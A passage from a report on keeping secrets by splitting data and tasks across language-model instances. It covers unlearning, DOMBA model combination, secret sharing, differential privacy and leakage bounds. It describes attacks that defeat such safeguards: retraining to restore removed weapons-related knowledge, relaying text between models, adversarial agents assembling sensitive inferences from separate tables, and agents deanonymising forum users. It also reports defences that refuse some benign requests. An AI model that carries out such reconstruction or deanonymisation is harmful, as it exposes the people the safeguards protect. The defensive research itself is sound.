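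All of these methods require control over the original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. The researchers copy the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, and then delete the copies. They then lightly apply RMU, an unlearning method, to remove remaining hazardous knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the method lowered a Qwen3.5 model's score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and ordinary further training raised it only to 42.8%. With the best competing method, further training raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%.

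The remaining 42.8% may not reflect much knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%. The competitor's rise to 78.3% is much harder to explain this way.

### Combining two submodels by their minimum

Leaving out modules protects restricted documents, but the model also loses the harmless things it could have learned from them, such as house style. A company's model trained on only one department's emails may write poor emails. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) proposes a way to use all the documents while suppressing the secrets in them. It trains two submodels on different documents and combines them so that the resulting model favours only words to which both submodels assign a high probability.

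First, the company sorts its documents by access level, the permission needed to read them, and assigns each level to one of two groups. It then trains one submodel on each group. Suppose submodel A learns from the defect reports and submodel B from the locations and repair times. For any unfinished sentence, each submodel assigns a probability p(w) to every word w that could come next.

The combination begins by converting these into relative probabilities,

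r(w) = p(w) / G,

where G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the submodel gives to all n words in its vocabulary, that is, the nth root of their product. A relative probability of 4 means that the submodel considers the word four times as likely as a typical one. The combined model takes the smaller of the two values for each word and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(w) = min(r_A(w), r_B(w)) / Σ min(r_A, r_B).

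Suppose the sentence is "The transformer at Mill Lane is …" and the vocabulary has only four words. Submodel A, which was trained on the inspector's report, gives "failing" a probability of 64%, while Submodel B, which was not, gives it 4%. With the numbers below, G happens to be 0.16 for both submodels.

| Next word | p in A | p in B | r in A | r in B | Smaller r | Combined p | Plain average of p |
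|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failing | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| working | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| new | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| noisy | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The smaller values add up to 2.5, so "failing" ends up with 0.25 / 2.5, or 10%. A plain average of the two submodels would have left it at 34%, nearly as likely as the top word. One drawback is that "new" rises to 40%, although neither submodel gave it more than 16%, because neither gave it a very low probability.

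Segal and colleagues call the method min-bounded because the combined value can never exceed a fixed multiple of the smaller one. The multiple is 1 for the minimum itself and 2 for the harmonic mean, 2xy / (x + y), which gives slightly better text but slightly weaker protection. The plain average has no such limit, so a secret can be revealed even if only one submodel gives it a high value.

### How much the minimum gives away

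Segal and colleagues measure what gets through by the exposure of a word by one model over another, defined as the ratio of its relative probabilities in the two. In the example, the exposure of "failing" by A over B is 4 / 0.25 = 16. For the combined model, G is 0.2, so the relative probability of "failing" is 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5 and its exposure over B is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The plain average would give an exposure of about 6.3.

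An exposure of 2 is also the best any combination could do here. Segal and colleagues prove a lower limit that depends on how much the submodels disagree. Dividing the larger relative probability by the smaller for each word in the table gives 16, 4, 1 and 4, which have a geometric mean of 4. With any combination, at least one word must have an exposure of at least the square root of that mean, which is 2, over one of the submodels. The minimum never exceeds this limit for any word. Two submodels will agree about most words in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the limit should usually be low.

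So far, the combined model hides the defect from everyone, including the engineer who is allowed to see it, so the last step is to make a version for each access level. For the engineer, the company trains submodel B further on the defect reports. Both of the engineer's submodels have then learned that the transformer is failing, so the minimum no longer suppresses the word.

Segal and colleagues tested the method on 22,742 reviews of 50 films and 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish, treating each film or dish as an access level. Cast members' names and distinctive ingredients served as the secrets. They used OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, because a modern model's training data might already have covered the films. The table compares their full method with one unprotected model trained on everything and a separate model for each level. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts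 text that its user is allowed to see, so lower is better. Secret detection measures how well an outsider could use the model's probabilities to tell a real secret from a decoy, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Secret detection, recipes | Secret detection, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unprotected model | 15.61 | 41.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
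| Separate model per level | 27.87 | 54.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
| DOMBA | 16.85 | 42.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The combined model predicts permitted text almost as well as the unprotected one, and far better than the separate models do. Protection is good but incomplete, since 0.62 is clearly above guessing. The largest exposure Segal and colleagues observed for any word was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for a plain average.

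These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small model. The method works only if the two groups of documents share no secrets. If one of the power company's purchasing records also mentions that the Mill Lane transformer is failing, both submodels learn it and taking the minimum doesn't suppress it. Segal and colleagues expect that most organisations can find a suitable division because their documents cover diverse topics. The power company would be a hard case because its three tables all describe the same equipment, and free text in one often refers to another.

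The limit on exposure also applies to each word separately, so exposure could add up over a secret several words long. Segal and colleagues didn't test users who have several access levels, such as the maintenance planner. The company has to run two models for every answer, and the server's administrator has both submodels and can query either one directly.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

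All these methods assume that a model can't learn a fact if nobody trains it on a document that states the fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that this can be false. They gave five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, made-up names such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements giving their distances and directions from known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so each statement alone revealed little about its location. They asked the model what City 50337 was, without any of the distances in its context or a chance to reason in writing. On average, it named the right city 56% of the time.

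The model could use the inferred fact as well as state it. When asked to pick out a typical food of the hidden city from among dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct answer a probability of 57%. In another task, models were trained only on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues could correctly identify the coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 trained versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 trained versions of GPT-4.

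Suppose the power company removes every address from the defect reports before training a model on them, but leaves in how long crews took to drive to each site from three named depots. Each driving time alone is as harmless as one distance to City 50337. Together, the times might let the model locate the substation on a map, even though a search of the training data would find no addresses.

Treutlein and colleagues were cautious about how broadly their findings apply. The models performed unreliably, especially when they had to discover which two mathematical functions had produced a set of numbers. The training sets also consisted almost entirely of relevant hints, while real documents mix such hints with other material. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of the time could infer anything dangerous in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they both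 attempted, and both are now far behind the strongest models. The old failures are therefore weak evidence that a current model would miss the driving times.

Dividing the hints among separately trained models helps against this kind of inference. A model trained on the distances from only one depot can't work out a position, however capable it is. But a user with access to all three models can ask each for its driving times and calculate the position by hand, or give the times to a fourth model.

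### Supplying the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned a subject can still work with it when someone supplies the text, as the fourth model would have to. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them first removed documents about biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then restored some of the harmless ones. The stricter version used keywords alone and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

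The filtering worked well at keeping knowledge out of the weights. The models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues then used another AI model to help write a second test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, made the models much worse at answering even with the abstract. No combination of safeguards withstood every attack in the study.

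This open-book test was easy because each answer was in a single short passage. It shows that a filtered model can find answers in a text on a subject left out of its training data, but not that it could combine twenty technical papers, identify which of them is wrong, and fill in the steps that all of them omit. A person who knows no virology would struggle with that even in a good library, and a filtered model might too.

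The power company's route-planning model, though, can explain a defect report that a user pastes into its context, even if it has never seen one before. A user who can also reach the model trained on defects only has to copy text between the two to get around the separate training. Separate training protects the company if the company also controls who may use each model and no search tool gives the route planner access to the reports.

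O'Brien and colleagues argue that when harmful information is easy to find online, a model with a search tool adds little danger, because a person could run the same search. They also point out that, because a model can use text it wasn't trained on, a provider that keeps its model on its own servers could train it without the dangerous material, put that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. The power company could do the same with its defect reports, and could then withdraw a contractor's access without retraining anything.

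## How much does each part reveal, and how does it add up?

Who can read a part matters less if the part reveals nothing. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a number into pieces so that a single piece reveals nothing about it, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Language models usually can't work with pieces like that, so each instance gets a readable fragment, which reveals a little. What the fragments reveal tends to add up, and sometimes two parts reveal everything when combined, even though neither reveals anything alone.

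### Shares that reveal nothing

Adi Shamir's 1979 method, secret sharing, hides a number in a line. Suppose the power company grades each transformer from 0 (sound) to 10 (about to fail), and the one at Mill Lane has a grade of 7. The company picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and uses the line

y = 7 + 3x (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0. Three instances each receive one share, the value at x = 1, 2 or 3. The first share is 10. The other two would be 13 and 16, which leave remainders of 2 and 5.

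The first share gives its instance only one point on the line, a value of 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit that point with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all eleven grades. Because the company chose the slope at random, each grade is exactly as likely as before. Leakage is how much an answer changes the aggregator's belief about the protected fact, and here it is zero.

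Two shares reveal the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret.

The company can also choose how many holders must collude to recover a secret, which the ordinary three-table split doesn't allow. Recovering a line takes two shares. Adding an x² term with a random coefficient raises that to three, and each further power of x raises it by one. But the guarantee depends on the company picking a new random slope for every secret. If the slope were always 3, anyone who knew that could work out the grade from one share.

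But an instance can't do much with the number 10. If the company turned a whole defect report into shares, each would look like random characters, which a language model can't summarise. A model can only work on a fragment that is meaningful, and whatever makes the fragment meaningful to the model also makes it informative to an aggregator. Commercial services also require users to send their prompts word for word to the provider's servers (*Ask in the Crowd*, 2026).

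### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation partly avoids this problem by letting the parties calculate directly on their shares, so that only the result becomes readable. Addition is easy. Suppose a second transformer has a grade of 2, which the company hides in the line 2 + 5x, with shares 7, 1 and 6. Each instance adds its two shares, which gives 6, 3 and 0 modulo 11. These values lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the two grades, and no instance has learned either grade.

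Multiplication takes more work. The product of two lines is a parabola, so recovering it takes three shares instead of two, and every further multiplication raises the number again. The holders can keep that number down only by exchanging messages during the computation. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token it writes, along with other operations that are even harder to do on shares.

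In principle, a customer could use this to get an answer from a model without showing anyone the prompt. In the two-party version, the customer also learns nothing about the model's weights. PUMA, the first system to run a model of 7 billion weights this way, took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). At that rate, a 300-token summary of a defect report would take about 25 hours. PUMA uses three parties and assumes that all of them follow the protocol, even if they are curious about the data. BumbleBee, a two-party system, needs about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

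Smaller models are much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) has two servers process 128 tokens in about three seconds with BERT-large, a 2018 model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it. But the servers exchange 2.4 gigabytes of data and need 37 gigabytes of keys prepared in advance. For a model with 70 billion weights, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic per token. Sending that data over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 24 to 77 minutes per token. Adding parties slows inference further. In tests in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for a very small network from under a second to several seconds.

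The provider also has to agree to run the protocol, so a customer can't simply add this protection to an existing service. A faster alternative is trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor that the server's operator can't look into. It adds less than 7% to the running time, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the model inside the sealed area still receives the whole prompt.

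For the power company, I think it makes sense to run the multi-party computation in simple programs rather than in the language model, because the score for each piece of equipment, pᵢ × dᵢ × nᵢ, takes only two multiplications. Three model instances could each read one table and produce its column as before. Three small programs could then multiply and sort the columns as secret shares, so no single assembler would hold all the inputs. This would remove one of the worst weaknesses of dividing by data.

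### Dividing a prompt's tokens among servers

A method that needs less computation is to give each server only some of a prompt's tokens, so that none can read the whole. Suppose a defect report says, "The transformer at Mill Lane is leaking oil and won't last the summer", and two servers receive alternate words. One gets "The … at … Lane … leaking … and … last … summer". The other gets "transformer … Mill … is … oil … won't … the". Someone reading either set could make a good guess at the problem, because ordinary language is predictable enough to fill in many of the gaps.

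The servers can't work entirely separately either, because a language model processes each word using the words before it. They have to exchange hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. The hidden state for "leaking" contains information about "transformer" and "Mill", so a server that never receives those two words may still be able to recover them from it.

Research on models divided by layer gives an idea of how much hidden states reveal. In this arrangement, the customer's computer runs the first layers and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) points out that some developers of these systems had acknowledged the privacy risk without measuring it. The customer usually runs few layers because the purpose is to leave most of the work to the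 server. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the customer does only a small fraction of the computation.

Running more layers before sending the states doesn't necessarily hide the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) finds that someone with access to the model's weights can recover the original text with high probability, even from last-layer states. Its comparison used prompts of only ten tokens, and longer ones may be harder to recover. Still, it recommends treating these states as just as sensitive as the text. A company that divides tokens among servers therefore needs to protect the traffic between servers as carefully as the defect report.

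### How fragments narrow the field

A fragment doesn't have to state the protected fact to be useful. Suppose someone in a city of 120,000 has sent the power company an anonymous complaint, and an aggregator wants to know who it was. One instance's notes show that the writer works nights, which is true of 1 person in 20. Another's show that the writer drives an electric car (1 in 10), and a third's that the writer moved to the city this year (1 in 60). If the traits are independent, the share of people with all three is

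1/20 × 1/10 × 1/60 = 1/12,000,

or roughly one candidate in 10,000. That leaves ten people in the city. One more independent trait with a frequency of 1 in 10 would leave the writer and, on average, about one other person.

It can help to measure information in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The three traits reveal about 4.3, 3.3 and 5.9 bits, and identifying one person among 120,000 takes about 16.9. Adding the bits is equivalent to multiplying the fractions, so a designer could in theory keep a running total of what the instances have revealed.

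The total is only right if the traits are independent. If everyone who moved to the city this year works nights, knowing that the person works nights adds nothing, and 200 candidates remain. If very few newcomers work nights, fewer than ten remain. A designer who looks at each trait separately can't tell which case applies.

### Two careful hospitals

A common defence is to make the details in each release less specific, so that every person in it resembles several others. Under k-anonymity, each record must share its identifying details, such as age range and postcode area, with at least k − 1 other records. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) showed how this can fail when two organisations release data about the same people.

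In their invented example, two hospitals in one city publish anonymised records. Alice's employer knows her postcode, that she is 28, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Four records in the first hospital's data match her, listing AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. Six records in the second hospital's data match her, listing AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each hospital followed the rule, and neither could have found the problem by checking its own release.

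Ganta and colleagues then tested this on two sets of American census records, with occupation as the protected fact. They drew two overlapping samples from each set, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately. With groups of at least five, combining the releases exposed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first set and about 60% in the second. The second set distinguished 247 occupations and the first only 14, which probably explains much of the difference, since two lists drawn from many possible values have fewer in common by chance. The aggregator could narrow the occupation down to four possibilities for more than 60% of the shared people in the first set and about 95% in the second.

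These tests assumed that the aggregator could always find each person's group. Under one of the anonymisation methods, a simple technique did so for about 70% of people, so the real figures might be lower. Larger groups reduced the exposure. Stricter rules, which require some variety of occupations within each group, also helped but still allowed considerable leakage, because two varied lists can have only one occupation in common. These rules also made the data much less precise. In one comparison, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under one rule and nearly 1,300 under another.

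The power company's instances are in the same position as the hospitals. The defects instance might report that one of four transformers in a district is failing, and the repairs instance might report that one of six transformers on a certain supplier's list needs a part that takes 200 days to arrive. If only one transformer is in both groups, the two answers identify it.

### Reconstructing a table from rough answers

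Giving less precise answers wouldn't protect the company much if an aggregator can ask enough questions, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003.

Suppose the company has 1,000 transformers, and users can name any group of them and ask an assistant how many are failing. To hide whether any particular transformer is failing, the assistant gives each answer with an error of up to 10. An aggregator asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of failing transformers that matches every answer to within 10. At least one such list exists, because the true list matches.

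Let m be the number of failing transformers that the aggregator's list shows as sound. The assistant has answered a question about exactly this group. Its answer is within 10 of both the true count, m, and the list's count, 0, so m is at most 20. By the same argument, the list shows at most 20 sound transformers as failing. The aggregator therefore has at least 960 of the 1,000 right, even if none of the assistant's answers was exactly right.

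Nobody can ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version of the result. If the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of rows (about 32 here), an aggregator can recover nearly the whole table by asking about randomly chosen groups. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of rows, and a standard optimisation program can find the list.

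The theorem applies only if the aggregator can choose the groups freely, so it doesn't apply if the company publishes only one fixed count per district. A chatbot that answers any question about the defect table is much closer to the situation Dinur and Nissim described. The company then has to add a lot of noise or limit the number of answers, and it needs a way to decide how much noise to add and how many answers to allow.

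### A budget for leakage

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, provides a way to decide. It limits how much any one row can affect what the public sees. Take two versions of a database, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one row. A randomised method A of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

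With ε = 0.1, changing one transformer from sound to failing can make any given answer at most 1.105 times as likely. The company can achieve this for a count by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 transformers.

The limit holds whatever else the aggregator knows. Suppose an aggregator knows the state of every transformer except the one at Mill Lane, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is failing. After one answer at ε = 0.1, that estimate can rise to at most 1.1%. There was no such limit on what Alice's employer could learn from the hospitals' data.

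Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy has a simple rule for composition, the way leakage accumulates over several answers. The values of ε add up. Fifty answers at 0.1 give a total of 5, which allows the aggregator's odds to rise by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, so its estimate could go from 1% to about 60%. The total has to grow because averaging repeated answers cancels much of the noise. If someone asks the same question fifty times and the assistant adds fresh noise each time, the average will typically be within about two of the true count.

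The sum is a worst case. Later theorems give a smaller total, about 3.9 in this example, if the company accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance that the limit fails. But keeping the total low still makes the answers much less accurate. To keep the total for fifty answers at 0.1 under the simple rule, the company would have to use 0.002 for each, and the average error would be 500 transformers out of 1,000.

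Splitting can help here if the company splits by row. When each answer draws on a different set of rows, the total is the largest single ε instead of the sum. Giving each district its own instance would meet this condition, but giving each table its own instance would not, because the same transformer appears in all three tables.

Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, extend this by dividing a database at random and answering each question from a separate part. They also assume a weaker aggregator who knows how the entries are distributed but not what they are. For a database of 32,768 entries, they could answer 128 questions under a limit that would allow only 12 with ordinary differential privacy at the same accuracy. But the guarantee is weak because its allowance for failure, δ, is about 4.5%. A method that simply published each entry with that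 probability would satisfy the guarantee while exposing nearly 1,500 entries. The aggregator they mainly consider is also weaker than the retired engineer, who knows many of the transformers personally.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for some of the secrets in this report. It protects individual rows but not facts about the whole dataset, so it would hide whether one person is in the intelligence agency's telephone directory but reveal roughly how many people work there. For the power company's ranking, the planner needs to see the rows that differential privacy would obscure. Calibrated noise is also hard to add to text, such as a sentence about leaking oil.

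### Measuring the leakage of a forbidden answer

For free text, a measure based on the aggregator's beliefs may be more useful than one based on rows. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start with a question whose correct answer a user should not learn. They compare the probability that the user gives to that answer before and after talking to the model, and define the impermissible information leakage as

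leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the answer now seems. The factor in front of it reduces the score if the user still doubts the answer. Suppose a saboteur's belief that Mill Lane is the worst case goes from 10% to 90%. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. If the belief goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02. Becoming confident in a wrong answer doesn't count as leakage, because it doesn't help the saboteur.

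Glukhov and colleagues then consider a provider that limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε. Each conversation starts fresh, so the safeguard can't take earlier ones into account. They prove that over k answers

total leakage ≤ k × ε + dependency,

where the last term measures how closely the answers are related to one another once the protected fact is fixed. It is zero if, for instance, every answer follows from that fact by a fixed rule. In that case leakage simply adds up, as in differential privacy.

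The dependency term can also account for all the leakage. Shamir's shares 10 and 2 each reveal nothing about the grade, so k × ε is zero, yet together they reveal it completely. Something similar happens when the company uses codes. "K27 is about to fail" reveals nothing about Mill Lane to someone without the code list, and "K27 is at Mill Lane" reveals nothing about K27's condition, so a limit on each answer would allow both. The bound is therefore less reassuring for split tasks, because a good split tends to move the leakage from the separate parts into the relationship between them.

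To enforce the limit, Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that sometimes returns nothing. It gives the model's real answer with probability

t = ε / (the worst expected leakage from any one answer),

up to a maximum of 1, and otherwise returns an empty reply. Suppose the worst answer would leak 1 unit and the provider will tolerate 0.5 units over ten questions. Even if the dependency term is zero, each answer may leak only 0.05, so the safeguard can answer just one question in twenty. An honest user loses 95% of the model's usefulness on every question to which the safeguard applies. And because the limit concerns the average, the one answer that gets through may still give everything away.

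A more sophisticated safeguard could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard of this kind also limits what an honest user can learn. The limit is ε plus a term that depends mostly on how different the user's question is from the forbidden one. Someone asking about transformer paint could still get full answers. But the maintenance planner and the saboteur want the same ranking, so for them that term is almost zero, and the company can only protect the ranking by finding out who is asking.

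The theory is hard to apply. To set ε, a provider would need to calculate the worst case over every question and every kind of prior knowledge, and nobody knows how to do that for a large model. The provider would also need to know k, the number of answers that have reached one aggregator, which the aggregator can hide by using separate accounts.

### Leakage along a chain of agents

Agents often work in sequence, with each passing its output to the next. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) studies sequences in which each agent has private information and a limit on how much of it the agent's output may reveal. The paper measures this leakage by mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another.

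If each of N agents reveals at most ε about its own private information, they prove that the final output reveals at most

(2^N − 1) × ε

about all of it together. With five agents and a limit of 0.1, that is 3.1, six times the 0.5 that one would get by adding the limits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage is amplified along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

The formula is only an upper bound, and a step in the paper's proof leads to a tighter one. An agent's output can draw only on its own private information and the message it received, so in total it reveals at most ε plus whatever that message already revealed. Repeating this along the chain gives a bound of N × ε, or 0.5 for the five agents, so under the paper's assumptions the leakage can't grow exponentially.

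Even with a limit on each agent, the total information revealed can still grow with every agent added, so a limit that is adequate for two agents may be too loose for twenty. Each limit also covers only an agent's own information, so an agent can satisfy it while passing on everything the previous agent told it. The proof also assumes that the agents' secrets are independent, which is untrue of three tables about the same transformers.

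Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested chains of two to five small models on medical and financial questions. With a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on the medical questions, the average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This result doesn't test the bound, because the agents had no limits and the figure is an average per agent, not the total in the final output. It does suggest that each agent leaked more in longer chains.

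Training the agents with a penalty for leakage reduced those figures to 0.06 and 0.14. With five agents, the penalty raised the share of cases in which an adversary failed to infer the private information from 21% to 70%, and lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 87% to 81%. That trade-off seems reasonable, but the company would have to retrain its agents, which it can't do with most commercial models.

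The analysis also assumes that the aggregator sees only the final output. Suppose one agent sends a random number, 3, to a second agent, which adds it to a secret grade of 7 and passes on 10. Neither message reveals anything about the grade by itself, so both agents meet a local limit of zero. But an administrator who reads both messages in the log file can subtract 3 from 10 and recover the grade.

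## How much have aggregators reconstructed in practice?

Leakage bounds describe the worst case, and real aggregators may reconstruct much less. The evidence on actual attempts is patchy. It includes an experiment with AI agents that hold separate tables, a series of 2026 studies in which language models identified who wrote anonymous texts, and a weapons laboratory's test in the 1960s of how far a few young physicists could get using public sources. The aggregators often succeeded, but the researchers had usually given them an advantage at the start.

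### Questioning the table-holders one by one

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built a setup similar to the power company's three assistants. Each agent holds a table that the others can't read, but it knows what kind of table each of them has. An adversary called Alice questions the agents in turn and tries to infer a fact that no single table contains.

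In one scenario, Alice wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Her notes match employee numbers to flights. Three other agents hold the payment records, the employees' names and departments, and the travel approvals. If nobody stops her, she can link a flight to Jane Smith in Marketing, who used a company voucher with Manager B's approval.

The experiment used 119 scenarios, balanced between sensitive inferences like this one and benign inferences that also require several agents' answers. The benign scenarios are needed because an agent that refused every question would block every sensitive inference. A sensitive scenario counted as blocked if Alice failed to infer the fact for any reason, including her own mistakes.

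Patil and colleagues gave Alice a correct plan for each scenario, which told her whom to ask for what. A real aggregator would have to work out the plan itself, so as far as planning is concerned, the results approximate an upper bound on leakage. But Alice ran on Qwen3-32B, a modest model by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might carry out the same plan with fewer errors.

The study compared several defences. Under plain reasoning, an agent thinks step by step about its own table and has no list of sensitive combinations. In the "theory of mind" defence, the agent also receives such a list and the questioner's earlier queries. It estimates what the questioner is after and refuses if she seems to be collecting most of a listed combination. In the collaborative defence, the agents show each other their past exchanges with the questioner and vote on each query, and a single vote to refuse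 blocks it.

| Agents' model | Defence | Sensitive inferences blocked | Benign inferences completed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| | Modelling the questioner's aims | 88.8% | 57.1% | 73.0% |
| | Shared histories and voting | 86.5% | 70.2% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| | Modelling the questioner's aims | 96.6% | 52.9% | 74.7% |
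| | Shared histories and voting | 89.9% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | Plain reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
| | Modelling the questioner's aims | 94.2% | 61.6% | 77.9% |
| | Shared histories and voting | 88.0% | 66.3% | 77.2% |

An average of 50% across the blocking rate and the benign success rate means no protection, since an agent that refused everything would get the same score. With Qwen under plain reasoning, Alice reached the sensitive fact 68.9% of the time and the benign one equally often. The agents apparently didn't distinguish between the two, and the 31.1% of "blocked" cases were probably mostly ordinary failures to finish the task. GPT-5 did distinguish between them, even without a list of what was sensitive.

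Modelling the questioner's aims stopped most sensitive inferences, but with Gemini it also reduced the number of benign tasks completed by about a fifth compared with plain reasoning. With voting, agents completed slightly more benign tasks than with plain reasoning on all three models, although around a third still failed. In the Honolulu case, agents that modelled Alice's aims refused her the payment records, names and approvals. The voting agents released the payment records but refused the names and approvals, which was enough to keep her from learning a name.

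Voting among several agents beat every other defence only with Gemini, by about three points. With Qwen, a single agent that voted several times scored slightly higher, averaging 78.7%. With GPT-5, plain reasoning plus the list and the query history also scored slightly higher, averaging 78.0%. Both of these leads are less than a point, which is too little to mean much with 119 scenarios.

The list of sensitive combinations did little by itself for the weaker models. With the list, Qwen blocked 35.8% of sensitive inferences and Gemini blocked 33.7%, and adding the query history barely helped. They seem to have needed an explicit instruction to check whether someone was collecting the pieces of a sensitive combination. The list also requires someone to identify the facts to protect in advance, which the power company can do for its ranking but a general chatbot provider often can't.

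### Pooling the histories

The agents with the best-balanced results on Gemini partly undid their separation by sharing a record of questions and answers. The record leaves out the tables themselves, but the answers contain rows from them.

Suppose the maintenance planner asks the locations instance about Mill Lane, then asks the defects instance what is wrong there, and then asks the repairs instance how long a replacement would take. Before the last instance replies, all three read the two earlier answers so that they can vote. Each now has most of the information about Mill Lane, and the planner's ordinary work would add more sites every day. A dishonest contractor who can read only one instance's context would get information that previously required collusion among three. The experiment doesn't measure this risk, because Alice is the only adversary and the table-holders are all honest.

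The company could share less by having an ordinary program record which tables each account has asked about for each asset, much as the Chinese Wall rule does, and warn an instance when someone is about to complete a set. GPT-5's result with the query history suggests that a capable model may not need to see the other agents' answers. But queries can also reveal private information. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that work with private company documents and search the web for missing information. It assumes that an adversary who sees only the search queries can piece together the private facts.

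### Putting names to anonymous writing

People who write under a pseudonym also split information about themselves, usually unintentionally. They may mention a city in one comment, a former employer in another and an unusual hobby two years later. Deanonymisation means linking such writing to the person's real name or to another of their accounts.

In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that tidy data could be re-identified without language models, by matching supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the task with 1,000 Netflix users. When the aggregator had eight slightly inaccurate ratings from the target, the old method and GPT-5 both succeeded about 99% of the time, so language models add little when the data is a table with plenty of overlap. With two ratings,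 GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, the old method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53.3%.

With free text, the difference is much larger. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and access to web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Its recall, the share of all targets it named correctly, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its claims that were right, was 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

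They also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model summarises what each person has revealed, a search program finds the most similar profiles, and stronger models choose among them and estimate how certain the match is. The system reports a match only if that estimate is above a chosen level. At 99% precision it matched 45.1% of the people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method matched 0.1%. Similarity search without the reasoning models matched 4.4%, so most of the gain came from comparing the details of a few plausible candidates.

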